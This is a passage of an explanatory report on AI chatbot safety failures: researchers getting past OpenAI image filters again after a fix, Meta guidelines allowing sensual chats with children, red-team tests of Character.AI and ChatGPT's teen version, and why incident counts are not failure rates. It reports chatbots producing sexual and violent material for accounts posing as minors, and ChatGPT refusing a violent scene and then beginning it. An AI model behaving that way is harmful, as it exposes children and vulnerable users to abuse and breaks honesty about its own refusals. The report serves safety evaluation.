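Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, was particularly concerned that the prompt did not specify what the images should show, according to MyJoyOnline's fuller report. OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt and had several other layers of protection. The researchers then made small changes and got disturbing images again.

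Malwarebytes, a security company, reports that Mindgard wrote to OpenAI in May and had apparently received no answer by June 22, although OpenAI responded to the BBC. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the same weakness affected Grok.

This case comes closest to a failure of the model and of the filters that should have caught its output. Professional testers triggered it, and nobody has established how many ordinary users saw similar images. Earlier testing could have found it, since a small outside company did. But a test set of only requests for forbidden images would have missed it, because this prompt did not ask for one.

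### Chatbots and minors

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, with guidelines for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots could say. The chatbots were allowed to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to praise a child's attractiveness, but not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. They were also allowed to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

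Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It called the examples about children erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about the document. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding better protection for children. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to minors.

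The company's written policy was at fault. It allowed sensual replies to children, so a judge following it would have marked them as acceptable, and more testing against it would not have helped. An outsider reading the policy could spot the problem immediately.

The document doesn't show how often such conversations took place. Wall Street Journal reporters had drawn Meta's chatbots into sexual role-play in April 2025, using accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured and estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to users under 18 over 30 days, or one reply in 5,000. A teenager who received 20 replies a day would get a sexual one about every eight months if the failures were spread evenly, and far more often if he was looking for them.

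Character.AI lets users chat with invented characters, many of them written by other users. In 2025 ParentsTogether Action, a US campaign group, had adults spend 50 hours talking to 50 of these characters through accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296 interactions.

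The testers chose the characters and steered the conversations, so a typical child might not have encountered harm as often. They also counted interactions per hour rather than per reply, so the result can't be compared with a failure rate. Still, adults posing as children found sexual material hundreds of times in little more than a working week, and the company could have run the same test before opening the service to 13-year-olds. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* describes separate tests in which Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and others also easily produced sexual misconduct.

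The model wrote the replies, but Character.AI also contributed by building a service around emotional role-play and letting children use it. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 the following month.

Common Sense Media (2026) also judged Grok unsafe for teenagers because the chatbot identified minors poorly and frequently produced sexual and violent material. The organization got a very different result for explicit output when it tested ChatGPT's teen version, but rated that version just as harshly overall.

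Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rates the product Unacceptable Risk, the organization's worst rating. The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half between July 13 and August 17, before OpenAI introduced the teen version, and the rest between August 25 and September 28. They gave ages from 13 to 17 for most accounts and generally left the default protections on.

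ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play before and after the launch, according to Common Sense Media's full assessment, but some less direct prompts got through. When a tester asked whether the chatbot was cheating on them, it answered as if it were their partner. It also said it would not act out a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence. OpenAI's rules for minors forbid violent role-play in the first person, so this reply broke them even though it was not graphic.

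The "unacceptable" rating came mainly from failures to offer crisis resources and alert parents, rather than from toxic or explicit output such as sexual conversations with children. Child psychiatrists identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. ChatGPT offered one in 77% of replies before the launch and 74% after it, below Common Sense Media's threshold of 95%. Parental alerts also failed to arrive for more than a dozen new accounts whose users explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

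Teenagers who claim to be adults are less protected. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days with many signs that the user was a child, including some prompts that gave the user's age as 13. None of the accounts switched to the teen version.

OpenAI disputed the assessment and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI told the testers that alerts can begin only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and some test accounts were newer than that. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the teen version may not explain every difference.

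A perfect record on sexual role-play is good evidence against frequent failures but weak evidence against rare ones. A model that failed 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of handling 100 such requests without a failure. A few hundred clean replies therefore provide little reassurance about failures that matter even if they happen only once.

### What happened to the people exposed

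The evidence that people saw this material is strong, but there is much less evidence of how it affected them. Jim Nightingale, a researcher at Mindgard, wrote that the images of dead women left him in tears. The South Korean students who got language models to produce insults about their own group showed a sharp rise in distress immediately afterward. Neither case shows how long such effects last.

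The closest evidence on how fake sexualized images affect the people in them comes from real photographs. Samantha Bates (2017) interviewed 18 women after someone shared their intimate pictures without permission, and participants described anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. Fake images may have similar effects when acquaintances believe they are real or use them for harassment. But women who volunteer for such interviews may have suffered more than average, and many people whom Grok digitally undressed may not know the images exist.

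There is even less evidence about children. In the best-known case, a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after months of romantic and sexual conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death. Tests in which adults pose as children show what a chatbot will write to a child, but not how a real child would react.

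No one seems to have measured whether Tay's or Grok's antisemitic posts changed what readers believed or made Jewish users feel less safe on the platforms.

### Why incidents don't add up to a rate

Counting reported incidents can't show how often models fail, because the count depends on how easily people find and report each failure:

reported incidents = outputs × failure rate × chance that someone reports a failure

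Suppose a chatbot that posts publicly produces 100 abusive replies per million, and people report half of them. A private companion app produces 10,000 per million, and its users report one in a thousand. For every million replies, the chatbot would have 50 reported incidents and the app would have 10, although the app fails a hundred times as often.

Incidents vary just as much in size. The OECD's entry on Grok covers about three million images, while another entry could describe a single threatening reply. Journalists and regulators focus mostly on the worst failures, so a sexual exchange with a child may lead to a lawsuit while many mild insults go unrecorded.

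The CCDH's figure of 65% is the share of sexualized images among those Grok posted on X during 11 days when using it to undress people in images was a craze. It is not a failure rate for Grok, because it leaves out requests that Grok refused and images that people made privately, and it includes pictures their subjects may have wanted.
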